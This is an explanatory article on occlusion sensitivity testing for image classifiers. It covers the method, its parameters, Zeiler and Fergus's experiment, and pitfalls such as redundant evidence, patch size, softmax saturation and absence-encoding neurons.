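# Occlusion sensitivity testing: does an image classifier use the object or its context?

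## How is an occlusion test run?

In an occlusion test, the tester hides one region of an image at a time and records how far an image classifier's score for a class falls. A large fall means that the hidden region mattered to the result. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether a network that labels a photograph correctly has located the object or has only used the surroundings. The method is also called occlusion sensitivity, and researchers still use it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes it as common in work on prostate cancer and other tissue images.

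### The classifier and the question

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and picks a label for it from a fixed list. Its last layer produces one raw score per label, called the logit, which can be any number, negative ones included. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of the $C$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

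The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Since every logit appears in the denominator, the probability of one class can fall even when its own logit stays the same. Suppose the only classes are "duck" and "goose", with logits of 4 and 2. The duck probability is then 0.88. If the goose logit rises to 4 while the evidence for a duck stays the same, the duck probability drops to 0.50.

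The classifier may be a convolutional network or a vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image and computes how strongly the pixels at each position match each filter. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so their values depend on larger areas of the image. The last layers compute the logits. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into a grid of squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer mixes information between all the tokens, however far apart their squares are, and the last layer computes the logits from an extra token that stands for the whole image.

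A classifier might correctly label a photograph of a duck on water as "duck". If nearly all the ducks in the training images were swimming, water predicts the label quite well, and the classifier could score highly without having learned much about ducks. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Thoma, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a model that has to tell sled dogs from Chihuahuas might rely only on snow in the background. Accuracy on test images from the same source would not reveal this, because those images contain the snow too.

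The object is the pixels that show the thing named by the label, such as the duck in a photograph labeled "duck". The context is everything else in the image, such as the water, the reeds, or a second bird of another species. This division is clear enough for most photographs, though some cases are awkward, such as the duck's reflection, which is duck-shaped but counts as context. To run the occlusion test, we cover the duck, then cover the water, and compare the classifier's outputs.

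### The procedure

In practice, the tester moves a small square patch over the whole image without outlining the duck first. The tester then compares object and context by looking at where the large falls in the classifier's score are.

1. Choose the class whose score to follow. This is usually the correct label or the label that the classifier predicted.
2. Choose the size of the patch, the stride (the number of pixels the patch moves between one step and the next) and the fill (what replaces the hidden pixels, such as a flat grey).
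3. Run the classifier on the intact image and write down the score.
4. Put the patch in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill, and run the classifier on this masked copy.
5. Record the score drop, which is the intact score minus the masked score.
6. Go back to the intact image, move the patch one stride to the right, and repeat. At the end of a row, move down one stride and start again from the left.
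7. Colour each position according to its score drop. The resulting picture is the occlusion map.

Written as a formula, with $x$ for the image, $r$ for the hidden region and $f_c$ for the classifier's score for class $c$, the score drop is

$$D(r) = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with region } r \text{ replaced})$$

Here is a very coarse test with made-up numbers. The image is 225 pixels square, and the patch is 75 pixels square with a stride of 75 pixels, so it has nine positions in a 3 by 3 grid. The duck is in the middle. On the intact image, the classifier gives "duck" a probability of 0.90. Each cell shows the probability with that region hidden, followed by the drop from 0.90.

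| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.88, drop 0.02 | 0.85, drop 0.05 | 0.89, drop 0.01 |
| Centre | 0.74, drop 0.16 | 0.20, drop 0.70 | 0.81, drop 0.09 |
| Bottom | 0.86, drop 0.04 | 0.62, drop 0.28 | 0.92, drop −0.02 |

Hiding the centre lowers the classifier's output by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, compared with 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 for the top left corner. On this image, the output therefore depends heavily on the region containing the duck. The drop of 0.28 for the cell just below the centre is harder to interpret, because that cell may contain water, the lower edge of the duck, or both, and a 75-pixel patch is too large to test them separately.

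The bottom right cell has a negative drop because the score rose when the patch covered it. This change is too small to support a conclusion, but MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* gives an example with larger ones. It uses the network GoogLeNet to classify a photograph of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. The network has no label for that cross and gives "miniature poodle" only 0.23, ahead of "toy poodle" at 0.17 and "Tibetan terrier" at 0.11. Hiding the dog's head, back or ears lowers the "miniature poodle" score, while hiding the mouth or legs raises it. Hiding the mouth lowers the "Tibetan terrier" score, however. The same pixels can therefore have opposite signs in two maps of one image, so readers need to know which class a map follows to interpret it. Each run of the classifier produces scores for all classes, so one set of masked images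 is enough to make maps for any number of them.

### Which score, and what happens where patches overlap

The formula doesn't specify whether $f_c$ is a logit or a probability. Zeiler and Fergus mapped the probability, while the *Occlusion sensitivity* manual page for Xplique, a Python library for explaining classifiers, defines the drop using the logit.

Choosing between logits and probabilities can change the map a good deal when the classifier is very confident. Suppose the duck logit is 10 and the only serious rival has a logit of 2. Hiding the duck's head lowers the duck logit to 7, a drop of 3 that would stand out on any map. The duck probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933, a drop of about 0.006. However, the duck logit alone misses the case above, in which it stays the same and the goose logit overtakes it. Both scales are valid, but a reader has to know which one a map uses.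 A probability also can't drop by more than its starting value. Laika's "miniature poodle" probability started at 0.23, so the colours of her map don't compare directly with those of an image that starts at 0.90.

Testers usually set the stride smaller than the patch, so the patches overlap and a pixel has several drops in the classifier's score associated with it. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8, a pixel in the middle of the image lies under 16 patches. Testers usually average these drops. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, moved a 35-pixel patch filled with the mean pixel value in steps of 8, measured the drop in logits, and divided the total at each location by the number of masks that had covered it.

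Averaging gives water right next to the duck part of the duck's drop, because many of the masks that cover that water also cover the duck. The bright area in the map therefore extends past the duck's outline by up to the width of a mask, and this halo is not evidence that the classifier used the water. Water farther from the duck than that is a fairer test of whether the classifier uses context.

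### How many runs it takes

Each position of the patch costs one run of the classifier. For a square image of width $W$, a patch of width $k$ and a stride of $s$, the number of positions is

$$N = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The expression in the outer brackets is the one that *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) derives for the positions of a filter along one side of an image, and the reasoning carries over: the patch starts at the left edge, takes as many whole steps as fit, and the starting position adds one. Squaring covers both directions.

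Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A patch 35 pixels wide with a stride of 28 has 7 positions along each side, so the test takes 49 runs, plus one for the intact image. A patch 32 pixels wide with a stride of 8 has 25 positions along each side, so it takes 625 runs plus one. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs and produces a finer map. Software can enlarge a 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph and smooth it, but this adds no measurements to the original 49.

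Because of the rounding, the last patch in each row of the 49-run test ends at pixel 203, and a strip of 21 pixels along the right and bottom edges is never covered. If the water is in that strip, the test can't show whether the classifier uses it. Some programs avoid the gap by letting patches hang over the edge, but then the formula no longer gives the exact count. Fong and Vedaldi report 784 masks, 28 along each side, which fits a stride of 8 on a 224-pixel image with overhang. The formula gives 576 because it counts only patches that fit entirely.

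This is manageable for one photograph, but the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, require about 2.5 million runs at 49 per image and about 31 million at 625. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes the test as feasible only on selected parts of a tissue image, because the computation grows with the number of regions. Sending masked copies through the network in batches saves time but doesn't reduce their number. Very small patches require many more runs, such as 5,476 for a 224-pixel image with Xplique's default patch size and stride of 3 pixels.

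### Variants

Zeiler and Fergus drew a second map from the same runs. It shows the most probable label at each position of the patch instead of the score drop. Thoma calls the pair the "correct class heatmap" and the "most-likely class image". In the duck example, eight of the nine cells in the second map must still be labelled "duck", because their duck probability is above one half and no other class can score higher. The centre's duck probability is only 0.20, so its label is uncertain. It might be "goose" or "lakeside", and "lakeside" would suggest that the remaining water supports a label of its own. The second map shows a change only when the most probable label changes. It's also easy to misread, since the label at a position is the classifier's answer when that position is hidden and does not name what is visible there.

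Other variants change the fill. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, replaced the flat grey with 11-by-11 patches of random pixels and moved them in steps of 3, which gave about 5,000 masked copies of each image. They recorded the activity of single units inside the network instead of the standard class score, but the masking works the same way. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that a single-coloured square may add features of its own, because convolutional networks respond strongly to edges. Fong and Vedaldi also tried soft-edged discs that blur the image beneath them. Whether a drop in the score comes from the lost content or from the fill is a large, separate question.

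A third group of variants hides superpixels, one by one, instead of squares. An algorithm divides the image into these superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture. Their borders tend to follow those of things in the picture, so one superpixel might be the duck's head and another a stretch of water. Superpixels are fewer and less arbitrary than the regions covered by a sliding square. However, they differ in size, and hiding a large one may cause a larger drop only because more of the image is gone.

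Zhou and colleagues extended this test by removing parts of the image without restoring them. They divided an image into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose loss least reduced the score for the correct class, until the network misclassified the image. The segments left just before that point are roughly the minimum needed for a correct classification. When they tested a scene-classification network using segments outlined by people, the bed remained in 87% of the bedroom images.

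The position of a square patch matters on a vision transformer in a way that it doesn't on a convolutional network, because the transformer divides the image into fixed squares and turns each one into a token. If those squares are 16 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch aligned with them covers exactly four. If the patch is shifted by 8 pixels in both directions, it covers one square completely and eight partly, so eight tokens mix image content with fill. A stride of 16 pixels keeps the patch aligned with the squares.

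### What the software does by default

Most testers use a ready-made function, whose settings determine many of the choices described above. MathWorks provides one in MATLAB, called *occlusionSensitivity*. Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, and MONAI, a library for medical images, also include one.

| Software | Patch | Stride | Fill | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | 20% of image size | 10% of image size | mean of each colour channel | score drop |
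| Captum | user must choose | 1 pixel | zero | score drop, averaged over overlapping patches |
| MONAI | 16 pixels | 12 pixels (a quarter overlap) | smooth fade to zero at the centre | probability with the region hidden |

On a 224-pixel image, MATLAB's automatic settings give a 45-pixel patch and a stride of 22, which fits 81 full-size patches. Captum, with a 35-pixel patch and its default stride of 1, needs 36,100 runs, and it processes the masked copies one at a time unless the user asks for batches. Captum fills the patch with zeros, which are black only if the classifier takes raw pixel values. If preprocessing subtracts an average from the image, as Zeiler and Fergus did, zero stands for that average.

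MONAI returns both kinds of map, but the first shows the probability that remains after occlusion, so low values mark the important regions. Anyone who reads it as a map of score drops will mistake important regions for unimportant ones. MONAI's defaults also change. A version from 2020–2021 used a 15-pixel patch, a stride of 1 and the image mean as fill, so two people who ran "the default occlusion test" on the same scan a few years apart ran different experiments.

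## What did the original experiment show about object and context?

Zeiler and Fergus used three photographs to test whether an image classifier relied on the object or its context. In each one, the probability of the correct class fell when a grey square covered the labelled object, and they concluded that the model was "localizing the objects within the scene". These drops are good evidence that the network used the objects, but much weaker evidence about whether it also used the context. "Localizing" can also mean several things, and the experiment tested only one of them.

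### The network and the grey square

The classifier was a convolutional network with eight layers: five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and a softmax layer with one output per class. Zeiler and Fergus trained it on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet 2012, which cover 1,000 classes. Training took about 12 days on one graphics card. The correct label was missing from the network's five most probable labels for 16.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 18.2% for the 2012 network on which they based the design.

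They drew a probability map and a label map for each test photograph, but they don't give the grey square's size or stride, or explain how they chose the three photographs.

### The three photographs

One photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small long-haired dog, with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped a lot, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The parts of the dog still visible were not enough to keep the label "pomeranian", and the ball, which is context here, supported a label of its own. This supports the view that the network had not simply learned to label any picture of a ball on a lawn or a carpet "pomeranian".

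Another photograph shows a car, but its correct label is "car wheel", as given in the 2014 conference version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper. The wheel is the object, and the rest of the car is context. The "car wheel" probability depended most on the wheel. The other labels in the key to the label map are "racer", "cab" and "police van". These are all vehicles, so the bodywork probably supported those labels, just as the ball supported "tennis ball".

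The last photograph shows an Afghan hound among people. The class probability fell when the square covered the dog. The key to the label map has ten entries, including two breeds of setter but also "mortarboard", "academic gown", "neck brace" and "ice lolly". Thoma takes the confusion with "ice lolly" as a sign that the image needs further investigation. The label is odd, but the colour scale for this photograph ends at about 0.25, so the network never gave the hound a high probability. At probabilities that low, a small change in the scores can make an unlikely label the top prediction.

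### What the feature map was for

Zeiler and Fergus made a second measurement with the same square, for a purpose that had little to do with context. A filter's responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map, and the fifth layer has 256 of these. To find out what a feature map responds to, they had built a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers backwards. It keeps one response, sets all others in that layer to zero, and traces the response back to the pixels. This produces a picture of the structure that supposedly caused the response.

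Zeiler and Fergus also used the occlusion test to check their pictures of what feature maps respond to. For each photograph, they chose the fifth-layer feature map that responded most strongly to the intact image and recorded its total activity for each position of the covering square. When the picture showed a dog's face, hiding the face reduced the activity, as expected if the picture was accurate. They took this as validation of their other pictures too, although they report the check for only three feature maps.

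The strongest feature map and the class probability often depended on different regions:

| Correct label | Strongest feature map followed | Class probability depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | the dog's face | the dog's face |
| Car wheel | text on the car | the wheel |
| Afghan hound | faces | the dog |

Zeiler and Fergus explain the hound's case by pointing out that the classifier uses many feature maps, not just the strongest. A feature map can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the label, so its response alone doesn't show what the network's output depends on. This also applies to context. One of the fifth-layer feature maps they visualised responds to grass in the background of photographs that otherwise have little in common. The network had therefore learned to detect at least one kind of context, but none of the three occlusion maps shows which labels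 the grass detector affected.

### Five dog faces

The 2013 version of the paper contains a follow-up that the conference version omits. The question was whether the network treats the left eye of one dog as corresponding to the left eye of another, even though nobody had programmed it to recognise eyes. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. They recorded the list of feature values at layer $l$ before and after, $x_i^l$ and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ for dog $i$, and took the difference:

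$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$$

They kept only the sign of each difference, which tells whether covering the part lowered a feature, raised it or left it alone. Then they compared the dogs in pairs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\left(\text{sign}(\epsilon_i^l), \text{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists disagree. If covering the left eye changes four features of one dog by (+, −, +, 0) and the same features of another dog by (+, −, −, 0), the lists disagree in one place out of four. A low score means that covering the part had a similar effect on all five dogs.

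| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

The published table is headed "mean feature sign change", so 0.067 presumably means that about 7 in 100 features differed in sign for an average pair. At layer 5, both eyes score clearly lower than random regions. The nose also scores lower, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the random regions. At layer 7 the differences almost vanish, which Zeiler and Fergus tentatively attribute to the upper layers distinguishing between breeds.

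I would not lean on these numbers very hard, if only because there were five dogs.

The faces also pointed the same way, so the eyes may have been in similar positions in all five photographs, and masks in similar positions could cause similar changes whatever they cover. More importantly, the scores measure how consistent the effects of masking are across the dogs, not how much masking lowers the class score, and every mask covered part of a dog. The follow-up gives some evidence that the network registers parts of objects, but none about whether it uses context.

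### Does a drop on the object rule out context?

A classifier can use the object and the context together. In an invented classifier, the bird adds 5 to the "duck" logit, the water adds 3, and the only rival, "goose", always has a logit of 4. On the intact image, "duck" has a logit of 8 and a probability of 0.98. Occluding the bird lowers the logit to 3 and the probability to 0.27. This large drop of 0.71 correctly shows that the classifier uses the bird, even though the water supplies three eighths of the original "duck" logit.

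Zeiler and Fergus also covered the background, one square at a time, but this is a weak test of context spread over much of the image. If a square hides a quarter of the water and removes a quarter of its contribution, the "duck" probability falls by only 0.02, so the map would look almost flat over the water.

They also ran no separate control for the grey square itself, which can disturb a classifier regardless of what it hides. The background positions serve as a weak control, since the same square disturbed the classifier less there, but a square may have more effect in some places than in others whatever it covers.

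Zeiler and Fergus make a more careful claim in their discussion, that the model is sensitive to local structure and is "not just using broad scene context". The three photographs support this fairly well, but local structure can include things other than the object, such as a tennis ball next to a Pomeranian.

### Three meanings of "localise"

The claim that a classifier localises an object could mean that its score depends on the object's pixels. An occlusion test measures this dependence, and the score did depend on the object's pixels in the three photographs.

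It could also mean that the network represents where the object is, so that someone could read the position from its internal activity. This is plausible for the fifth layer, whose feature maps are grids, but the experiment doesn't test it, because Zeiler and Fergus added up the activity over the whole grid, which discards the position. The positions in an occlusion map come from the tester, who knows where the square was. A classifier that only checked whether a dog's face appeared anywhere in the image would produce much the same map. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted five images in a separate test, the network's output stayed stable, so the class probabilities probably reveal little about position.

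Finally, it could mean that the system can output the object's position. Thoma defines localisation this way, as finding a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) for every instance of a given class. The 2013 network outputs 1,000 probabilities and no coordinates. A person could draw a box around the dark part of an occlusion map, but for the Pomeranian that box would enclose the face and miss much of the dog.

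A training method that helps a network find an object's extent can even make it worse at classifying images. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* discusses methods that hide parts of the training images, which forces a network to rely on more than an object's most distinctive part. One of them, Hide-and-Seek, improved weakly supervised localisation, in which a network trained only on image labels has to locate the object, but it reduced classification accuracy on ImageNet.

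### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Hiding the duck tests whether it is necessary evidence, meaning that the prediction fails without it. Showing only the duck tests whether it is sufficient evidence, meaning that it supports the prediction on its own.

When object and context make up the whole image, these tests are linked. Removing the context is the same operation as showing only the object, so the object is sufficient exactly when the context is not necessary. Two masked images, one with only the object and one with only the context, therefore give four possible outcomes:

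| Object alone keeps the label? | Context alone keeps the label? | Object | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | necessary and sufficient | neither |
| Yes | Yes | sufficient, not necessary | sufficient, not necessary |
| No | Yes | neither | necessary and sufficient |
| No | No | necessary, not sufficient | necessary, not sufficient |

A classifier that identifies sled dogs from the snow alone belongs in the third row. The last row would include a classifier that outputs "duck" only when the image contains both a vague bird shape and water.

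The network stopped labeling the photograph "Pomeranian" when the square covered the dog's face, and covering the whole dog would very probably have had the same effect. So for this photograph, the context alone was not enough. But Zeiler and Fergus never showed the network the dog without its surroundings, so their result doesn't show whether the network needed only the dog or also something around it.

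The table also shows only whether the label stays the same. In the invented example, the classifier still labels the bird alone "duck", with a probability of 0.73, so the bird is necessary and sufficient for the label and the water is neither. Including the water still raises the probability to 0.98, so a classifier can use context that it doesn't need to produce the label.

### Earlier masking experiments on people

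Vision scientists were masking images for a similar purpose before 2013. In *Bubbles*, Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced a technique that shows viewers an image only through a few small, randomly placed windows and records whether they still answer correctly. Their technique reveals small regions, whereas the occlusion test hides them. Zeiler and Fergus don't cite it, so it is a precedent for their test but not a documented source.

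Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used this method with 45 people and ten faces. One group named the face, another gave its sex, and a third decided whether it had an expression. The experimenters adjusted the number of windows so that people were right 75% of the time. For each region, they then calculated the proportion of correct answers among the trials in which it was visible. At the finest level of detail, people relied on the eyes, mouth and chin to name a face, but mainly on the mouth to judge its expression. The useful regions depended on the question, much as an occlusion map depends on the class being tested.

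The technique needs only the viewer's answers, so it isn't limited to people. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) applied it to pigeons and found that the birds used some of the same facial features as human observers did.

A correct answer in such an experiment shows that the visible regions were sufficient. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, objected that this doesn't reveal what people use when they see the whole image. Gosselin and Schyns had checked their result by showing people only the helpful parts of faces, and people did about as well as with whole faces. But if a face has several features that would each be enough, people may normally use one or two and switch to others when the mask hides those. The helpful parts would then include features that people ordinarily ignore. Murray and Gold also report that, in their experiment with simple geometric shapes, the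 windows drastically changed how observers did the task.

In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for objects and backgrounds. People saw photographs for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects they had seen. With the background removed, they were right 93% of the time, so the object alone was nearly always enough. But the pattern of which images were easy or hard only loosely matched the pattern for intact photographs, with a consistency of 0.38. With images built from the regions that Bubbles had marked as useful, accuracy was lower, at 83%, but consistency was higher, at 0.56. The high accuracy may explain part of the gap, because when people get nearly everything right, there is little variation left to compare. The experiment showed that people could identify the object without its background, but did not establish that they ignored the background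 when it was there.

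## Why can a region matter although hiding it changes little?

A standard occlusion test hides one region and leaves the rest of the image visible, so the score drop measures only what that region adds to the rest. The drop can be close to zero even if the region alone would be enough for the label, and it can be large even if the region holds little evidence. Duplicate evidence, patch size and the softmax can all make the drop misleading in this way. A classifier may also use the absence of something from the image, which no mask can remove.

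### Two faces, either of which is enough

Suppose a photograph shows two Pomeranians on a lawn, and the classifier needs to see only one of their faces to recognise the breed. Its probabilities for "Pomeranian" might be:

| Visible faces | Probability | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | – |
| Left only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Right only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Hiding a region can change little if another region is enough for the same label. Suppose a photo shows two dogs on a lawn, and either dog's face is enough for the label "dog". If the patch is too small to cover both faces at once, the occlusion map is as flat over the faces as over the lawn. A reader might conclude that the classifier ignored the dogs, although it depends on them almost completely. This redundancy can also occur between object and context, for example if a duck and the water around it would each be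 enough for the label "duck".

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) gives a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small region was enough for the classification, yet removing that region didn't lower the network's confidence. To find out how common this is, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 squares. They then used a beam search, which adds one square at a time and keeps only the most promising sets, to look for small sets that kept at least 90% of the original probability with the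 rest of the image blurred or blacked out. For the convolutional network VGGNet, about 80% of the images had a sufficient set of ten squares or fewer, a fifth of the image's area.

It is less clear how many separate sets an image has. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets with no square in common, but this doesn't fit their breakdown by image, in which 79% of images have only one such set and about 18% have two or more. Even if the breakdown is right, nearly one image in five has at least two separate regions that would each be enough for the classification, and the search may have missed others.

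The amount of redundancy also depends on the network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search with 13 networks on 5,000 images. They also removed squares from the sufficient sets and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original probability. Five of the networks show the pattern:

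| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Squares per set | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50-C2, convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| Swin-T, transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The sets must overlap, because eleven separate sets of six squares would need 66 squares and there are only 49. Jiang and colleagues call ResNet50-C2 and similar networks disjunctive, because any of several small combinations of parts is enough for the classification, as in a logical "or". They call Swin-T compositional, because its score is built from many parts and its confidence falls gradually as parts disappear. Hiding one square may cause only a small drop in either network, because in ResNet50-C2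 another combination is still enough, and in Swin-T the square contributed only a small part of the score.

### Patches smaller or larger than the object

The parts of a single object can also be redundant, so a patch that hides only a little of the object may have no effect. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) demonstrated this in *SAM* with two artificial images of a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide. The ball was 84 pixels across in one image and 19 in the other. They ran the occlusion test on both images with patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide.

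The maps for the large ball were blank with patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels. Even the 29-pixel patch hid only about 15% of the ball, and the classifier could still label it "tennis ball" from the rest. Nothing else in the image could have supported that label, so the classifier must have used the ball, even though the maps didn't show it.

For the small ball, the marked region grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. Most of this growth occurs because a patch centered outside an object can still cover part of it. A patch of width $p$ touches a ball of width $w$ at up to $p + w - 1$ positions along each axis, which is 23 for the smallest patch and 71 for the largest. When the largest patch, 53 pixels wide, covers the small ball, about 90% of the pixels it hides are background. The background here was black, but in a photograph it might include a racket or the lines of a tennis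 court. A large drop then wouldn't show whether hiding the ball or hiding its surroundings had caused it.

Bansal and colleagues then tested 1,735 ordinary photographs on four networks and compared the maps made with a 29-pixel patch to those made with the other four sizes. Changing the patch size changed the maps a lot, and on average more than changing the settings of two other attribution methods changed theirs. Patches of 52, 53 and 54 pixels produced nearly identical maps, but the maps' accuracy at locating the object still varied by around 10% of its average.

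There is no agreed way to choose the patch size. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried patches of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and preferred 35 as a good trade-off between "sharp results and a smooth appearance". *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) chose 10 pixels for almost the same reason, though it filled the patch with sampled pixel values instead of a flat colour. A smooth appearance makes a map easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the map is right. Medical studies often settle on one size too. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* used 28 pixels for skin images, while *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection* used 8 pixels for photographs of the retina and 32 for X-rays of the knee.

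Testing at least two patch sizes would be safer, one well below the size of the object and one close to it. If only the larger patch causes a drop, the evidence is probably spread over the object. Very large images make the choice of size harder, because a cluster of tumour cells can be tiny compared with the slide. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) points out that the relevant evidence may fill less than 0.01% of such an image, so a test that removes pixels in equal steps can remove all of it in the first step.

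### The same loss at high and low confidence

The softmax can turn one loss of evidence into very different drops. Suppose hiding a duck's head always lowers the "duck" logit by 3, and "goose" is the only rival, with a logit of 2:

| "Duck" logit | Probability, intact | Probability, head hidden | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, falls to 5 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 3, falls to 0 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.612 |

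The head contributed 3 logits in both photographs, but the probability dropped nearly fourteen times as much in the second. In the first, the classifier had so much other evidence that its probability stayed close to 1. This effect, called softmax saturation, can make important regions look unimportant in the photographs that the classifier labels most confidently.

Logits are therefore the better scale when the probability for the intact photograph is close to 0 or 1, or when a tester wants to compare photographs with different starting probabilities. But a change in a single logit can mislead, because shifting every logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a mask lowers every logit by 3, the "duck" logit drops by 3 but the probability of "duck" stays the same.

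Zintgraf and colleagues used the log-odds of the class, which avoid this problem:

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

With one rival class, this measure is the difference between the two logits. It falls by 3 in both photographs, from 6 to 3 in the first and from 1 to −2 in the second. It also falls when the rival's logit rises. Probability is still the right scale for measuring how sure the classifier remains. Reporting both logits and probabilities requires no extra runs.

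Competing classes can also make the drop negative, so that hiding a region raises the probability of the original class. One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. In an invented example based on it, "Pomeranian" has a logit of 5 and "tennis ball" a logit of 4, which gives the dog a probability of 0.73. If hiding the ball lowers its logit to 1, the dog's probability rises to 0.98, although the dog's logit is still 5. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes the same effect, in which features of another object lower the probability of "dog".

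*Grad-CAM* likewise suggests that regions whose hiding raises the "tiger cat" score may contain other, confusing classes. Zintgraf and colleagues found that parts of a cockatoo's body counted against "cockatoo", most likely because they looked like evidence for "white wolf", the runner-up. They also compared maps before and after the softmax for a photograph of an elephant whose three top labels were all kinds of elephant. Before the softmax, the three maps looked alike, since similar features support all three labels. After it, the ears stood out as the feature that separated the winning label from the other two. Both maps are valid, but the one before the softmax shows which features look like this kind of elephant, while the one after it shows which features favour this kind over the others.

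### Evidence from something that isn't there

A classifier can also gain confidence from the absence of a feature. In another invented classifier, the "Border Collie" logit starts at 2, a black-and-white coat adds 4, and the snout of a Leonberger, another breed, subtracts 2. A photograph of a Border Collie gets a logit of 6. Hiding the coat lowers it to 2, but no mask can reveal that the absence of a Leonberger's snout mattered. The tester would have to add one to the photograph, which would lower the logit to 4.

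In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) looked in real networks for neurons that encode the absence of a concept. They define these as neurons whose activation falls when the concept is added to the image. They first trained a very small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Its output for "no green pixel" was positive when green was absent and negative when it was present. A standard attribution map for that output marked only the pixels of other colours, so it did not show that the output depended on green.

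They then turned to three networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the class scores, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a piece of another image, 48 pixels square, into a random corner. Some pieces were random, some came from images that activated the unit strongly, and some were those that activated it least. The average activations were:

| Network | Nothing pasted | Random piece | Most activating piece | Least activating piece |
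|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The random pieces have edges just as sharp as the others, so edges can't explain the large falls in VGG19 and ResNet-50. The effect in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is much smaller. Hesse and colleagues selected the least activating pieces because they suppressed the unit, so some fall was to be expected. The experiment shows that units with such inhibitory inputs are common, but not how much a typical class score depends on them. In one suggestive example, a unit that mattered for "Border Collie" responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of the Leonberger.

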